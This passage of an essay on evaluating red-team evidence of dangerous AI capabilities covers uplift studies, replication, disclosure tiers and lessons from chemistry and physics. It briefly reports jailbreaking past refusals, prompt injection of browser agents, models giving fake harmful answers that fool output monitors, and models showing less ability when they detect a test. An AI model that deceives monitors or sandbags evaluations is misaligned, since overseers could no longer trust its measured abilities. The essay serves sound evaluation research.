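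The data support a weaker conclusion than the one Walsh (2024) attributed to RAND in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that chatbots don't add to the danger of non-state groups attacking with biological weapons. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so a model that improved plans by half a point could easily have produced these results. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample could detect only differences of about one point, and write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

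The models also had their safeguards on. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to the internet, so the exercise partly measured refusals. Both models date from summer 2023. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The earlier exercise shouldn't be used as evidence about a current model, though its design is still worth copying.

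The experts scored each plan alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the lowest scorer explained their score, then the highest scorer did, and after a discussion everyone scored the plan again. This procedure, a version of the *Delphi method*, brings out reasons for disagreement that an average would hide. But the report doesn't state whether the experts knew which plans came from cells with a model. Four of the eight experts also had ties to RAND or Gryphon Scientific, which supplied all the testers.

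The testers' own impressions were unreliable. One cell with model B said it had gotten the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve.

### Reading the log for who did what

The three cells RAND added outside the main comparison show why an adjudicator needs the log. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had access to a model, and their plans scored only 2.12 and 1.25. No similar cell worked without a model, so these scores can't show whether the model helped a little or not at all.

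The third extra cell consisted of people highly experienced with language models, including in getting past their refusals. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of the fifteen. A short report could truthfully have stated that the best attack plan came from a team of skilled jailbreakers with an AI model, and most readers would have concluded that the model was responsible for the plan's quality.

That conclusion would have been wrong. Mouton and colleagues found from the chat logs and talking to the team that the team's biology score came mainly from careful reading of the academic literature. The team hadn't relied on the model for its central tactics either. It had also finished late, so only four experts graded its plan, without the formal discussion. The other plans lost more than half a point on average during that discussion. Losing half a point would have put the team's plan at about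 4.7, behind a cell in another scenario that scored 5.11.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a cell seemed to matter more than whether the cell had access to a model. With twelve cells, differences between people can easily hide a model's effect or be mistaken for one.

### Dividing a success between an expert and a model

Suppose the log of the invented takeover shows that the model worked alone until it controlled an ordinary workstation, then listed four ways to reach the central server. One of the attackers wrote "try the second one", and the model did so and completed the takeover.

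This attempt doesn't count under the written rule, but the panel can still learn something from it with little extra work. Someone can restore the network and the conversation to their state just before the hint and run the model from there many times. Suppose the model finishes in 16 of 20 runs with the hint, and in 4 of another 20 runs where it receives only the harness's automatic instruction to continue.

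The hint raised the chance of finishing from about 20% to about 80%. But the four takeovers without it had no human help from beginning to end, so they satisfy the rule that the original attempt broke. They don't show how often the model would succeed from a fresh start, because every run began from a point that the model may rarely reach.

A threshold about helping professionals requires a different test, in which the attackers also work without the model. Each of the four might attack ten similar small networks, one per day, five with the model and five with only the internet, in random order. The model also makes 20 attempts alone. The results below are invented.

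| Who attacks | Takeovers | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers with the internet only | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| Model alone | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| Attackers with the internet and the model | 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |

For a threshold about unaided break-ins, the relevant figure is 15%. For one about helping professionals, it is the rise from 30% to 75%. (The intervals treat the 20 sessions as independent, which is generous with only four attackers.)

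A panel may still want to know what share of the success belongs to the model. The *Shapley value* is a standard way to calculate this. It averages what each party adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The model adds 15 points on its own and 45 on top of the attackers, for an average of 30. The attackers add 30 on their own and 60 on top of the model, for an average of 45. The model's share of the 75 is then 40%. But no threshold uses that share, and a report that gave only the 40% would omit the figures a panel needs.

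Using the same people in both conditions removes the differences in skill that affected the RAND exercise, but an attacker who learns a technique from the model can use it in a later session without the model. This improves the control results and makes the model look less useful. The panel can compare the attackers' first sessions separately, although four sessions are too few to show much.

Many reports will have no control condition, so the panel will have to judge from the log whether the success came from the model. The panel can remove the labels that show which messages came from the tester and which from the model, then ask an outside expert which step was decisive. After the expert answers, the panel can check who supplied that step.

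These checks change how much a reported takeover should shift the panel's probability. In the earlier calculation, a reported takeover had a likelihood ratio of 60 to 10 and raised that probability from 20% to 60%. Suppose the checks reject 8 of the 10 false reports and mistakenly reject 5 of the 60 real ones. A report that passes then has a likelihood ratio of 55 to 2, which raises the probability from 20% to 87%. A report that fails has a ratio of 5 to 8, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 14%.

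## Have an independent team repeat the finding

All the checks so far rely on one team's records of its own test. If nobody had noticed the password left in the replica network's setup file, the panel would have overestimated the model even if the log was complete and the takeover genuine. A second team that built its own network would probably not make the same mistake.

People use "replication" for three different exercises. A *replay* runs the recorded inputs again on the same model version. A *protocol rerun* keeps the first team's harness, instructions, budget and success rule, and makes new attempts with them. In a *fresh attempt*, other experts receive only the claim and the success rule and work out their own method. For the invented takeover, the three would compare like this:

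| Exercise | What the second team takes from the first | What a success confirms | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | The log and the model version | The model can produce what the log records | Whether it would get that far again from the start |
| Protocol rerun | The harness, instructions, budget and replica network | Roughly how often the model succeeds in that setup | Whether the setup was fair, since a leftover password would help again |
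| Fresh attempt | The claim and the success rule | The ability doesn't depend on the first team's methods or mistakes | How often the first team's own method works |

A replay works best for a finding with a single message and a single answer. In a two-week exchange, the model will soon word an answer differently, and the attackers' recorded reply will no longer fit. The independent team can instead load the recorded conversation up to a chosen point and let the model continue from there. If the team has the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it can also calculate the probability that the model assigns to each recorded word. Long stretches of very improbable words would suggest that somebody edited the log or that a different version of the model produced it.

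A panel that can run all three should begin with the fresh attempt, because the second team can't forget the first team's method once it has read it. If the fresh attempt fails, the panel can hand over the harness and protocol, and then the log. If the team fails alone but succeeds with the first team's harness, the harness matters a great deal, and the panel should ask how easily a likely attacker could get one like it.

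### How often a replication misses a real ability

Suppose the model can take over the network, but only in 5% of day-long sessions. If the sessions are independent, a team that runs 20 of them has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no successes and missing the ability. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the team needs 59 sessions, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05.

| True chance of success per session | Chance that 20 sessions all fail | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of one success |
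| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The panel should decide the lowest success rate that would still worry it and plan the replication around that, rather than around the rate the first team observed. The four attackers succeeded once in nine attempts, which is a very rough estimate of the true rate and probably a high one, since a team that happens to succeed early is more likely to have a finding to report. If the true rate were one in nine, 26 attempts would give a 95% chance of another success, for about $5,800 in model use. If it were 3%, the same 26 attempts would give only a 55% chance. If an attacker could make a hundred attempts, a rate of 1% matters, and a 95% chance of finding a success at that rate would take 299 attempts and about $66,000.

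These figures are higher when sessions by the same tester are correlated. With four testers doing five sessions each and the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the chance that all 20 sessions fail rises from 36% to 54%. A 95% chance of at least one success would then take 100 sessions, with 20 testers doing five each, compared with 59 sessions if each had a different tester.

Four testers could do 59 day-long sessions in 15 working days. SecureBio got four days with Astra. A team of four could fit 16 sessions into that time and would miss an ability with a 5% success rate 44% of the time. A panel that reads "a second team could not reproduce the result" should ask how many sessions the team ran and calculate the chance of a miss before deciding what the failure means.

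A long search also gives testers more chances to record a false success, so a replicated success needs the same checks as the original.

### Why the result may not come back

The simplest obstacle to repeating a finding is that a model's outputs are partly random. Developers let users set a *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. According to *Version Drift*, a newsletter article on model evaluation, Anthropic states that the same request may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, contrary to what many people assume, and OpenAI says it makes a best effort to produce identical output but doesn't guarantee it. The independent team therefore needs to repeat each request many times with the original settings and compare success rates, because one failed replay of the invented takeover would show almost nothing.

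A model may also change or disappear. Developers often offer *pinned snapshots*, fixed versions that customers can request by name, but these keep behaviour steadier only until the developer retires them. If a finding matters to a threshold, the developer should undertake to preserve a copy of the model for a stated period. Along with the weights, the copy should include the developer's standing instructions to the model, the safeguards, the software that runs the model, the testers' harness and the replica network. If the developer gives the panel a hash of the whole package on the day of the test, a later team can check that it has received the same files.

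A model without safeguards is dangerous to store, so the copy should stay with the developer or with a government institute that can protect it. Testers who can't see the files can do a weaker check by recording the model's answers to a few hundred harmless questions during the original test and asking the same questions again later. If the pattern of answers has changed, the second team is probably testing a different model.

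Findings about safeguards are harder to repeat, because a developer that learns how people get past its refusals should fix the problem quickly, and the method then stops working on the public service. The panel can preserve the evidence without delaying the fix by arranging a *replication window*. The sponsor picks the second team before the first test begins. When the first team reports a success, the developer fixes the public service and keeps the old configuration running on a private copy for, say, six weeks, so that the second team can test it. For a claim about what the model is able to do, the patch makes no difference as long as the second team has the version without safeguards.

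The report itself has to identify the configuration tested. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard form for outsiders who find flaws in AI systems. It would record the system, the times, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and, where the flaw is in the model's output, how often it appears. They also want a coordination centre to pass reports on to every affected company, since flaws often transfer between similar systems. A panel can therefore also repeat a finding by trying the same method on a second developer's model. If it works there, a quirk of the first test environment is unlikely to have produced the result.

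### When the developer controls access

A second team can't repeat a finding if the developer refuses to give it access. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. They add that the EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

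Companies can obstruct independent testing without explicitly refusing it. They control the accounts that researchers need, and many block certain requests or limit what their models will do, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Longpre and Appel add that terms of service can deter people from looking for flaws, for instance by forbidding "reverse engineering". They ask companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules of engagement.

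The strongest remedy is to settle access before anyone knows the result. A sponsor can write into the first team's contract that a second team, chosen by the adjudicator, will get the same model version, budget and permissions. A developer that agrees to this in advance can't easily back out over an embarrassing finding. In Europe, the Commission can demand access if the developer still refuses.

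Some reasons for refusing are legitimate. A developer wants to keep its weights private, and testers don't want the developer to see their test material, because it could train the next model on it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that current arrangements protect this privacy poorly, particularly for evaluators. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a technical answer it calls double-blind evaluation. The test runs in a sealed computing environment where the evaluator can't see the Gemini weights and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and both sides can check this using cryptographic evidence. Such an environment suits replays and protocol reruns especially well, since their inputs already exist.

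### Skill that nobody wrote down

Experts often can't describe everything they do. One of the four attackers may know from habit when to let the model keep working and when to start again, but not think to write this in the protocol. A second team that follows the protocol exactly could fail to repeat the finding for that reason alone.

A panel can deal with this by involving an original tester in stages. If the second team fails with the full written record, one of the original testers joins it, first to answer questions, then to watch, and finally to take part, while someone logs each contribution. If the model succeeds only when the original tester is typing, the finding describes what that tester can do with the model. Whether that counts against the finding depends on whose attacks the threshold covers.

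### The June 2026 audit

Saban's June 2026 paper on browser agents, the source of the 0 in 140 result described earlier, also audits whether outsiders could reproduce the results of six recent red-team papers: RL-Hammer, WASP, TRAP, RedTeamCUA, MUZZLE and a study of pop-up windows. All six measure how often planted content makes an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for, so the audit is about resistance to manipulation and isn't evidence of how often findings of dangerous ability hold up. Saban checked which models were still available in April 2026.

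| Paper | Headline success rate | Original target models still available | Attack text released | Can outsiders regenerate the figure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL-Hammer | 98% on GPT-4o, 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o only, as an older model | No | Only with the program that writes the attacks |
| WASP | 58.3% | No | No | No |
| TRAP | 25% average across six models | Some | No | Partly |
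| RedTeamCUA | 42.9% and 60% on two models | One of two | No | No |
| MUZZLE | No figure given | Some | No | Partly |
| Pop-ups | 86% | Yes, as an older model | Partly | Partly |

A safer summary of Saban's audit is that none of the six papers received an unqualified yes. Saban's main claim is that four of them combine a retired model with unreleased attack text, which makes their figures permanently unreproducible at full fidelity, but the audit's table supports only a weaker claim. Only WASP has a target that is entirely gone and no released text. For TRAP, RedTeamCUA and MUZZLE, some of the models were still available. Saban also appears to list Claude Sonnet 4.5 as unavailable in one row and available in another.

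Saban then tried to recreate the attacks by hand from the papers' written descriptions and ran them on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 40 runs succeeded. The same 40 runs appear in the audit against RL-Hammer, WASP and TRAP, so no paper had 40 runs of its own. The entry for MUZZLE is based on only two runs, and two failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. GPT-5.4 also failed the ordinary email task in all ten of its runs. The attacks succeeded in none of the 28 runs in which the model could do its normal job.

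The remakes used new attack text and new models. Saban thinks the text explains most of the failure, because a program had optimised the wording of the strongest attacks and a description of the technique doesn't capture that wording. That is plausible, but the models also changed a lot. Saban cites Anthropic's own tests, in which automated attacks on browser agents succeeded 49.36% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6.

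Running the remakes on an original target would have distinguished between the two explanations, but Anthropic had retired the model that Saban registered for this purpose. GPT-4o was still available but couldn't complete the ordinary multi-step tasks in Saban's setup.

A panel should save the exact attack text, or the program that produced it, on the day of the test, because nobody may be able to rebuild it from the report's description a year later. Saban recommends releasing the text or program. If the text is too dangerous to release, a trusted body should hold it.

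### Repeating a finding that is too dangerous to publish

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure for papers that make safety claims about the most capable models. A claim can support less when its authors let others examine less of their work.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Release would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, scoring rules, version identifiers and instructions for a rerun | Full ordinary support |
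| Controlled | Public release would create a material risk, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for the redactions | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public statement of the claim and of why the other two tiers won't work | Context only, so it can't establish that a model is above or below a threshold |

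Authors request a tier and reviewers check the request. Otherwise authors could label everything too dangerous to show and avoid scrutiny.

The appendix illustrates the controlled tier with an invented submission for the 2,400-prompt claim about refusal training described earlier. The panel receives the full prompts and their sources, the grading instructions, the score for each prompt, the reasoning behind the threshold, a hash of the checkpoint, and instructions for accessing the checkpoint. The public gets a short summary and the panel's *adequacy statement*, in which the panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope and adds three caveats. Two are limits already listed in the scope statement, and the third is that the automated grader disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample.

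That last caveat is more serious than the panel's verdict suggests. An 8% error rate would mean about 190 wrong grades among the 2,400 prompts, and the invented authors never checked whether that many errors could move the model across the threshold. The example is also inconsistent, because the scope statement lists the grader's error rate as not estimated. A real panel should send back a submission with these problems.

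The invented panel also never reruns anything, but examines the material and judges whether the claim follows. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each submission takes 40 to 60 hours of work, shared among five to seven people. That is enough for careful reading but far less than the 59 day-long sessions that a fresh attempt to reproduce a rare ability can need. An adjudicator who adopts the controlled tier should therefore ask the host institution to run at least a replay, using the checkpoint already in the package.

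Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss several ways confidential review could fail, including capture, since few people are qualified to do the reviewing and many of them have ties to the companies. They would fill the panel with academics who have had no funding from a frontier laboratory for two years and with staff of national AI safety institutes. Members would serve fixed three-year terms and withdraw from cases involving anyone they had written with in the past five years. These rules are sensible, but the detailed protocol also admits staff of independent evaluators, provided no single developer supplies a majority of their organisation's funding. Staff of an organisation that got 49% of its money from the company under review would therefore qualify.

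Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that leakage is a real risk. Panel members would read the material in a secure environment, keep no local copies and sign confidentiality agreements, and the host would log every access. These controls would make it hard to take away 2,400 prompts, but they protect a short attack less well because a reviewer may remember it. For short attacks, the host's staff can run the replay and show the panel only the results.

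To limit the workload, the pilot would take at most five papers per conference cycle, and several institutions would share the work according to their expertise. A weapons claim, for example, might go to a government institute with chemical and biological specialists. If demand grew, the full panel would handle only the claims with the greatest consequences for policy. The conference would choose the host, since authors might otherwise look for the most lenient one. The limit of five would matter less to a regulator, which can expect fewer threshold cases in a year than NeurIPS has safety papers.

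The restricted tier suits a conference better than a treaty. Vishwarupe and colleagues mostly have reassuring claims in mind, and it makes sense to give those little weight when outsiders can't check them, but the same rule would apply to warnings. If testers reported that a model had given real help with a pathogen, and nobody outside could review the evidence, a conference could set the claim aside with little harm. A regulator that did so would risk public safety, which is a good reason to arrange in advance for confidential review of even the worst findings.

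### How the chemical weapons treaty does it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, already has outside laboratories do sensitive analysis in confidence. It can divide a sample from an inspection or an alleged attack and have more than one laboratory analyse it. It sends such samples only to laboratories it has *designated*.

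The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists the conditions. A laboratory needs accreditation from an internationally recognised body, and it must have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests. Its three latest grades must be three As, or two As and a B, so a laboratory with one C fails this condition even if its other two grades are As. In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. Four laboratories on the list had a C or worse among their last three grades, including a Polish one whose two previous grades were As.

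In the tests, laboratories get six samples and 15 days to identify any suspected chemical weapons compounds, Forensic Magazine reports. When real samples arrive, a laboratory receives three unlabelled containers holding the authentic sample, a control and a blank, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The analysts don't know which is which, so finding a nerve agent in all three would reveal an error.

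The OPCW also had to decide how to grade yes-or-no answers, as anyone testing red teams must. Its *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* describes the analysis as "primarily qualitative" and explains that existing international criteria can't be applied as they stand because they are based on quantitative results, so the OPCW wrote its own. Red-team findings often come as prose, but that doesn't rule out graded tests.

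According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation doesn't reveal which laboratories worked on a particular case, which makes it harder to put pressure on them. It also pairs laboratories so that staff can train at each other's premises, which is one way to pass on unwritten skills.

In an AI version, the panel might choose two red teams from a list of teams that recently scored well on models with known abilities, without telling the developer which ones. Each team would get three unlabeled models: the preserved version of the model in question, an older model known to lack the ability, and a reference model known to have it. The teams would work separately and report on all three.

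The system would also help guard against capture. Most of the designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence institutes, so few are independent of their governments, but the OPCW can spread the work across countries with opposed interests, such as the United States, Russia, China and Iran. An AI panel could likewise pair an evaluator funded by one developer with a team from a government that has no stake in that developer.

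The comparison fails in several places, most importantly in what a disagreement means. A chemical is either in the container or not, so if two laboratories disagree, one of them has probably made an error. A model may show an ability only some of the time. If two equally good red teams each ran 20 sessions on a model that succeeds in 5% of them, there would be a 46% chance that exactly one team found the ability, even if neither made a mistake. An AI panel therefore can't simply require two matching results, as it might for a nerve agent, and has to look at the combined number of sessions.

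A model may also show less than its full ability if it detects a test, whereas chemicals don't behave differently under analysis. Unlabelled containers work partly because the samples look alike, but an experienced tester may recognise a model from its style within a few minutes. Chemists know which compounds they are looking for and can buy or make reference samples of many of them. A reference model that can take over networks is expensive to build, dangerous to keep and out of date within a year.

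A preserved model is easier to retest than a chemical sample because it can be copied exactly and tested for as long as someone keeps it, while a sample degrades and is used up by analysis. Custody is harder, though, because inspectors take chemical samples away with them, while the model usually stays on the developer's own computers. Unless an outside body holds the preserved copy, or has at least checked its hash, the second team has only the developer's word that it is testing the same model as the first.

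## Decide how much an unreproducible success counts

Sometimes nobody manages to repeat a success. The developer may have retired the model, or a second team may have tried for weeks and failed. The adjudicator still has to rule, and could take any of these positions on the four attackers' single takeover:

- It counts for nothing in a threshold ruling until outsiders have reviewed or repeated it.
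- It counts in full, because a model that has done something once can do it.
- It justifies more testing or temporary restrictions, but not yet a ruling.

Each position is right about some findings. Which one fits depends mostly on how easily testers could have reported such a success by mistake.

### No weight until outsiders have reviewed it

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose disclosure tiers under which a claim can't establish that a model is above or below a threshold if outsiders can't examine the claim even in confidence. They justify this by what they call an *evidential inversion*. Researchers in most of machine learning disclose more when a result matters more, but for safety claims about the most capable models, they often disclose less when the result matters more. An image-recognition result usually comes with public code and a fixed test set, while a red-team summary about weapons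 comes as prose without a protocol.

If regulators credit successes that nobody may examine, testers and developers have little reason to allow examination. A stricter rule might lead some developers to publish less. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that if a laboratory can't allow even confidential review, that is itself "information about the claim".

Some apparent successes are also false in ways that testers can easily miss. The same paper cites research by Panfilov and colleagues on *strategic dishonesty*, in which a model answers a harmful request with material that sounds dangerous but doesn't work. Such answers fooled every automated output monitor the researchers tested.

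Other sciences have learned to distrust single successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes a project in which 270 researchers repeated 100 published psychology studies, once each. Only about 36% of the repeats matched the original in statistical significance, and the effects were roughly half as large. Another project repeated 13 classic psychology effects in 36 laboratories and confirmed 11 of them. A psychology effect is often a small difference between group averages, which chance can produce much more easily than a network takeover, so these figures are more relevant to uplift studies than to the takeover.

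Vishwarupe and colleagues, however, ask for review rather than repetition. Under their proposal, the takeover could still count after the model was no longer available if a confidential panel found the attackers' full log adequate, so losing the log would weaken the finding more than losing the model.

### Full weight as an existence proof

If the model took over the network once without help, it can take over that network, even if every later attempt fails.

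Physicists have sometimes accepted a discovery on a single observation. The historian Peter Galison calls such an observation a "golden event", one picture so clear that nobody needs further data, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). When physicists used the Gargamelle detector to look for a new kind of particle interaction, several of them found one photograph of a neutrino striking an electron particularly important. Others on the team cared more about a statistical comparison between the candidate events and the background.

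The philosopher Kent Staley replies that golden events also rest on a statistical argument. On this view, the photograph is convincing because the background would almost never produce one like it. The same reasoning applies to an existence proof from a red team, so a single success deserves nearly full weight if testers would almost never report one like it by mistake.

Medicine has a worked-out version of this argument. Doctors usually treat a report of one patient's bad reaction to a drug as weak evidence that needs larger studies. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of case in which one well-documented report is enough:

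- The damaged tissue contains the drug. A kidney stone may consist almost entirely of the drug triamterene, for example.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, such as mouth ulcers from aspirin applied there.
- A physical test on the patient demonstrates the reaction.
- The patient has an infection, and the microbe is the same as one in the product.

They add a warning about *innocent bystanders*. If a stone contains only a little triamterene, the patient may already have had stones, and the drug may have settled into one of them. They also accept that even a definitive case doesn't measure the risk, which still takes studies with independent data. (Hauben worked for the drug company Pfizer, which the paper discloses.)

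### When the panel can check the product by itself

These medical cases suggest that it may be enough for the panel to check the output and establish that the model produced it, without running the model again.

To check the takeover, someone can run the recorded commands on a fresh copy of the replica network without the AI model. If the commands take over the network again, the panel compares them with the developer's server records to confirm that the model wrote them. If a tester's message contained the decisive command, the model may not have been responsible for the takeover. If the rerun fails, the panel should look for trivial causes, such as a changed network address, before doubting the log.

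The method works for some findings and not for others:

| Finding | Can the panel check the product without the model? | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover of a replica network | Yes, by rerunning the commands on a fresh copy | Whether real companies resemble the replica, and how often the model succeeds |
| A program that exploits a software flaw | Yes, by running it against the same software | Whether the model found the flaw or copied a published attack |
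| A laboratory procedure | Partly, with a harmless stand-in | The steps that only the dangerous version needs |
| Help that made people better at a task | No, because the finding is a comparison between groups of people | Whether another group would show the same difference |

So the idea holds for the first two rows, as long as the claim is only that the model can do the task. Whether the model copied a published attack matters less than it may seem, because if the threshold concerns break-ins, a model that finds and uses a known attack without help has still broken in.

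Checking the output doesn't help establish how often the model succeeds, because a working set of commands looks the same whether the model produces it routinely or once in a thousand attempts.

### What a second team's failure shows

When nobody can check the product, the panel has to rely on repetition, and a failed repetition can be hard to interpret. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied this problem since the early 1970s. He told Jomisko (2013, *Harry's code*) that he began by interviewing scientists who were trying to copy a new infrared laser design. Only those who had spent time with people who already had a working laser succeeded. He concluded that they were learning a skill, much as people learn a language, and that written instructions weren't enough. Scientists call this *tacit knowledge*.

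The laser builders at least knew who had failed. A working laser made a lump of concrete smoke.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a result that took about 20 years to repeat. Physicists at Moscow State University had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, a property called Q, and reported values up to 400 million. Laboratories elsewhere had not got above about 50 million. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value. The Moscow physicist left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group hung it in 20 different ways over three weeks without success. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and told them that the crystal wasn't as good as he had said.

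The Glasgow physicists still believed the Russian physicist's result because they had watched him work. On his next visit, in June 1999, they measured a value above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The physicists who could not reproduce the Moscow result had been missing small details. The Moscow physicist used a very short suspension and a fine silk thread, greased just enough by running it across his nose or behind his ear. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days after others would have accepted the reading. A second red team can miss an attacker's unwritten habits in the same way.

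It would be dangerous for panels to forgive every failed repetition. A fraud would also say "That was the wrong crystal", and Collins remarks that the same sequence of events would almost disprove a claim of paranormal powers. The sapphire result was different because it broke no scientific law and because a false low reading was much easier to get than a false high one. A crystal can lose energy in many ways but hardly ever gains it by accident.

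A panel should therefore ask whether a test is more likely to produce false successes or false failures. A weak harness or a small budget can easily stop a model from taking over a network, but a takeover is unlikely to happen by accident, so a second team's failure is weak evidence against a well-documented success. False successes are more likely when experts grade laboratory advice by reading it, so a failed repetition should count for more there.

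Collins suggests that scientists report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, a team took 17 months and 165 runs to succeed the first time and now usually needs about seven runs per success. A second red team with figures like these would know how long to keep trying before its failure counted as evidence.

### The experimenter's regress and its critics

Collins's best-known argument concerns cases with no clear sign of success like the smoking concrete. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that a large aluminium bar he had built was detecting gravitational waves (faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory) about seven times a day. Feiten writes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a seminar handout on Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, that six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his opponents criticised five.

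Physicists can't tell whether a detector works without knowing whether it should be detecting anything, and they can't know that without a detector that works. Collins calls this the *experimenter's regress*. If the original team and the second team disagree, each can say that the other did the experiment badly, and more experiments of the same kind won't settle it. Collins found that physicists then judged their colleagues' work on other grounds, including personality, nationality and the prestige of their universities.

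Disputes between red teams can become circular in the same way. Suppose one team reports that a model gives real help with a pathogen and a second team finds no such help. The first team says the second doesn't know how to work with models, and the second says the first mistook plausible advice for good advice. If the panel judges the teams' competence by which result it believes, it can't then use their competence to decide which result to believe.

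The philosopher Allan Franklin has argued that evidence did settle the Weber dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. More generally, Franklin argues that scientists can check a result in many ways besides repeating it, such as testing the instrument on something known and ruling out other explanations. Feiten objects more simply that judging partly by reputation doesn't show that the physicists lacked scientific grounds.

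The critics also tested sensitivity directly by sending electrical pulses into their bars, and they eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. The results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. In his reply to Franklin, Collins says this need not have ended the argument, because Weber could have denied that an electrical pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Collins also denies having argued that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He and Franklin have since worked together and reached some agreement.

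Franklin's answer is more useful to an adjudicator, but Collins has found its weak point. The equivalent of the electrical pulse is a set of reference models with known abilities, like those in the proficiency test described earlier. The losing side can still object, as Weber could have, that a planted ability is nothing like a natural one. The panel should therefore get the developer and both teams to agree on the reference models before anyone has a result. Weber weakened his own case by accepting the pulses, and a party that has agreed to the reference models in advance will find it hard to reject them later.

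### A worked example

These figures are also invented. The panel again starts at a 20% probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and thinks testers would report a takeover 60 times in 100 if it had. The earlier calculation assumed they would falsely report one 10 times in 100 if it had not. This time the panel assumes 20, because the report is thinly documented and nobody has repeated the result.

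| What the panel has | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report yet | | 20% |
| A takeover with a thin record | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 43% |
| The same takeover, with a record good enough to cut false reports to 2 in 100 | 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 | 88% |
| The well-documented takeover, and then a second team's failure | 30 × (0.5 / 0.98) = 15.3 | 79% |
| The takeover with a thin record, as the only report released from ten campaigns | 0.9999 / 0.893 = 1.1 | 22% |

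The second team in the fourth row has an even chance of finding the ability if it exists, and also gives 2 false reports in 100. It therefore fails 50 times in 100 if the model has the ability and 98 times in 100 if it doesn't. That is a ratio of about 0.51, which does little damage to a strong finding. (Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the teams' mistakes are unrelated. If both used the same replica network, they may not be.)

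The bottom row applies the earlier point about withheld reports to a success. If the model has the ability, all ten campaigns would fail only about once in 10,000 times. But even if it doesn't, at least one would report a false success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10).

Hidden failures are common in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 92% of published results in psychology are statistically significant, although the average study has only about a 44% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Particle physicists dealt with a related problem in the 1960s. They were plotting so many graphs each year that signals strong enough to be accepted as new particles were likely to turn up by luck, so they lowered the accepted probability of a chance signal from 0.27% to 0.0064%.

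Better documentation protects a red-team finding in the same way. Suppose a sponsor runs ten campaigns, hides nine failures and releases the one success. With 2 false reports in 100 campaigns, that success still has a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, which raises the panel's probability from 20% to 58%. With 1 in 1,000, as might hold for commands that the panel has rerun itself, the ratio is about 100 and the probability rises to 96%.

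The false-report rate matters more than the testers' success rate. If the testers would have found the ability only 30 times in 100 instead of 60, the well-documented takeover would still raise the probability to 79%. If their false-report rate were 10 in 100 instead of 2, the probability would reach only 60%. A panel that can investigate only one of these rates should choose the false-report rate.

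### What the panel should do at each probability

A probability of 43% doesn't by itself tell the panel what to do. That also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *A* the cost of acting when it doesn't, and *I* the cost of failing to act when it does. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and not acting has an expected cost of p × I. Acting is cheaper when

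p > A / (A + I)

Kaur's earlier rule for releasing models is the same rule written in odds. The civil-court standard of "more likely than not" is the special case in which both mistakes are equally bad.

The useful thing about the formula is that each possible response has its own costs and so its own trigger:

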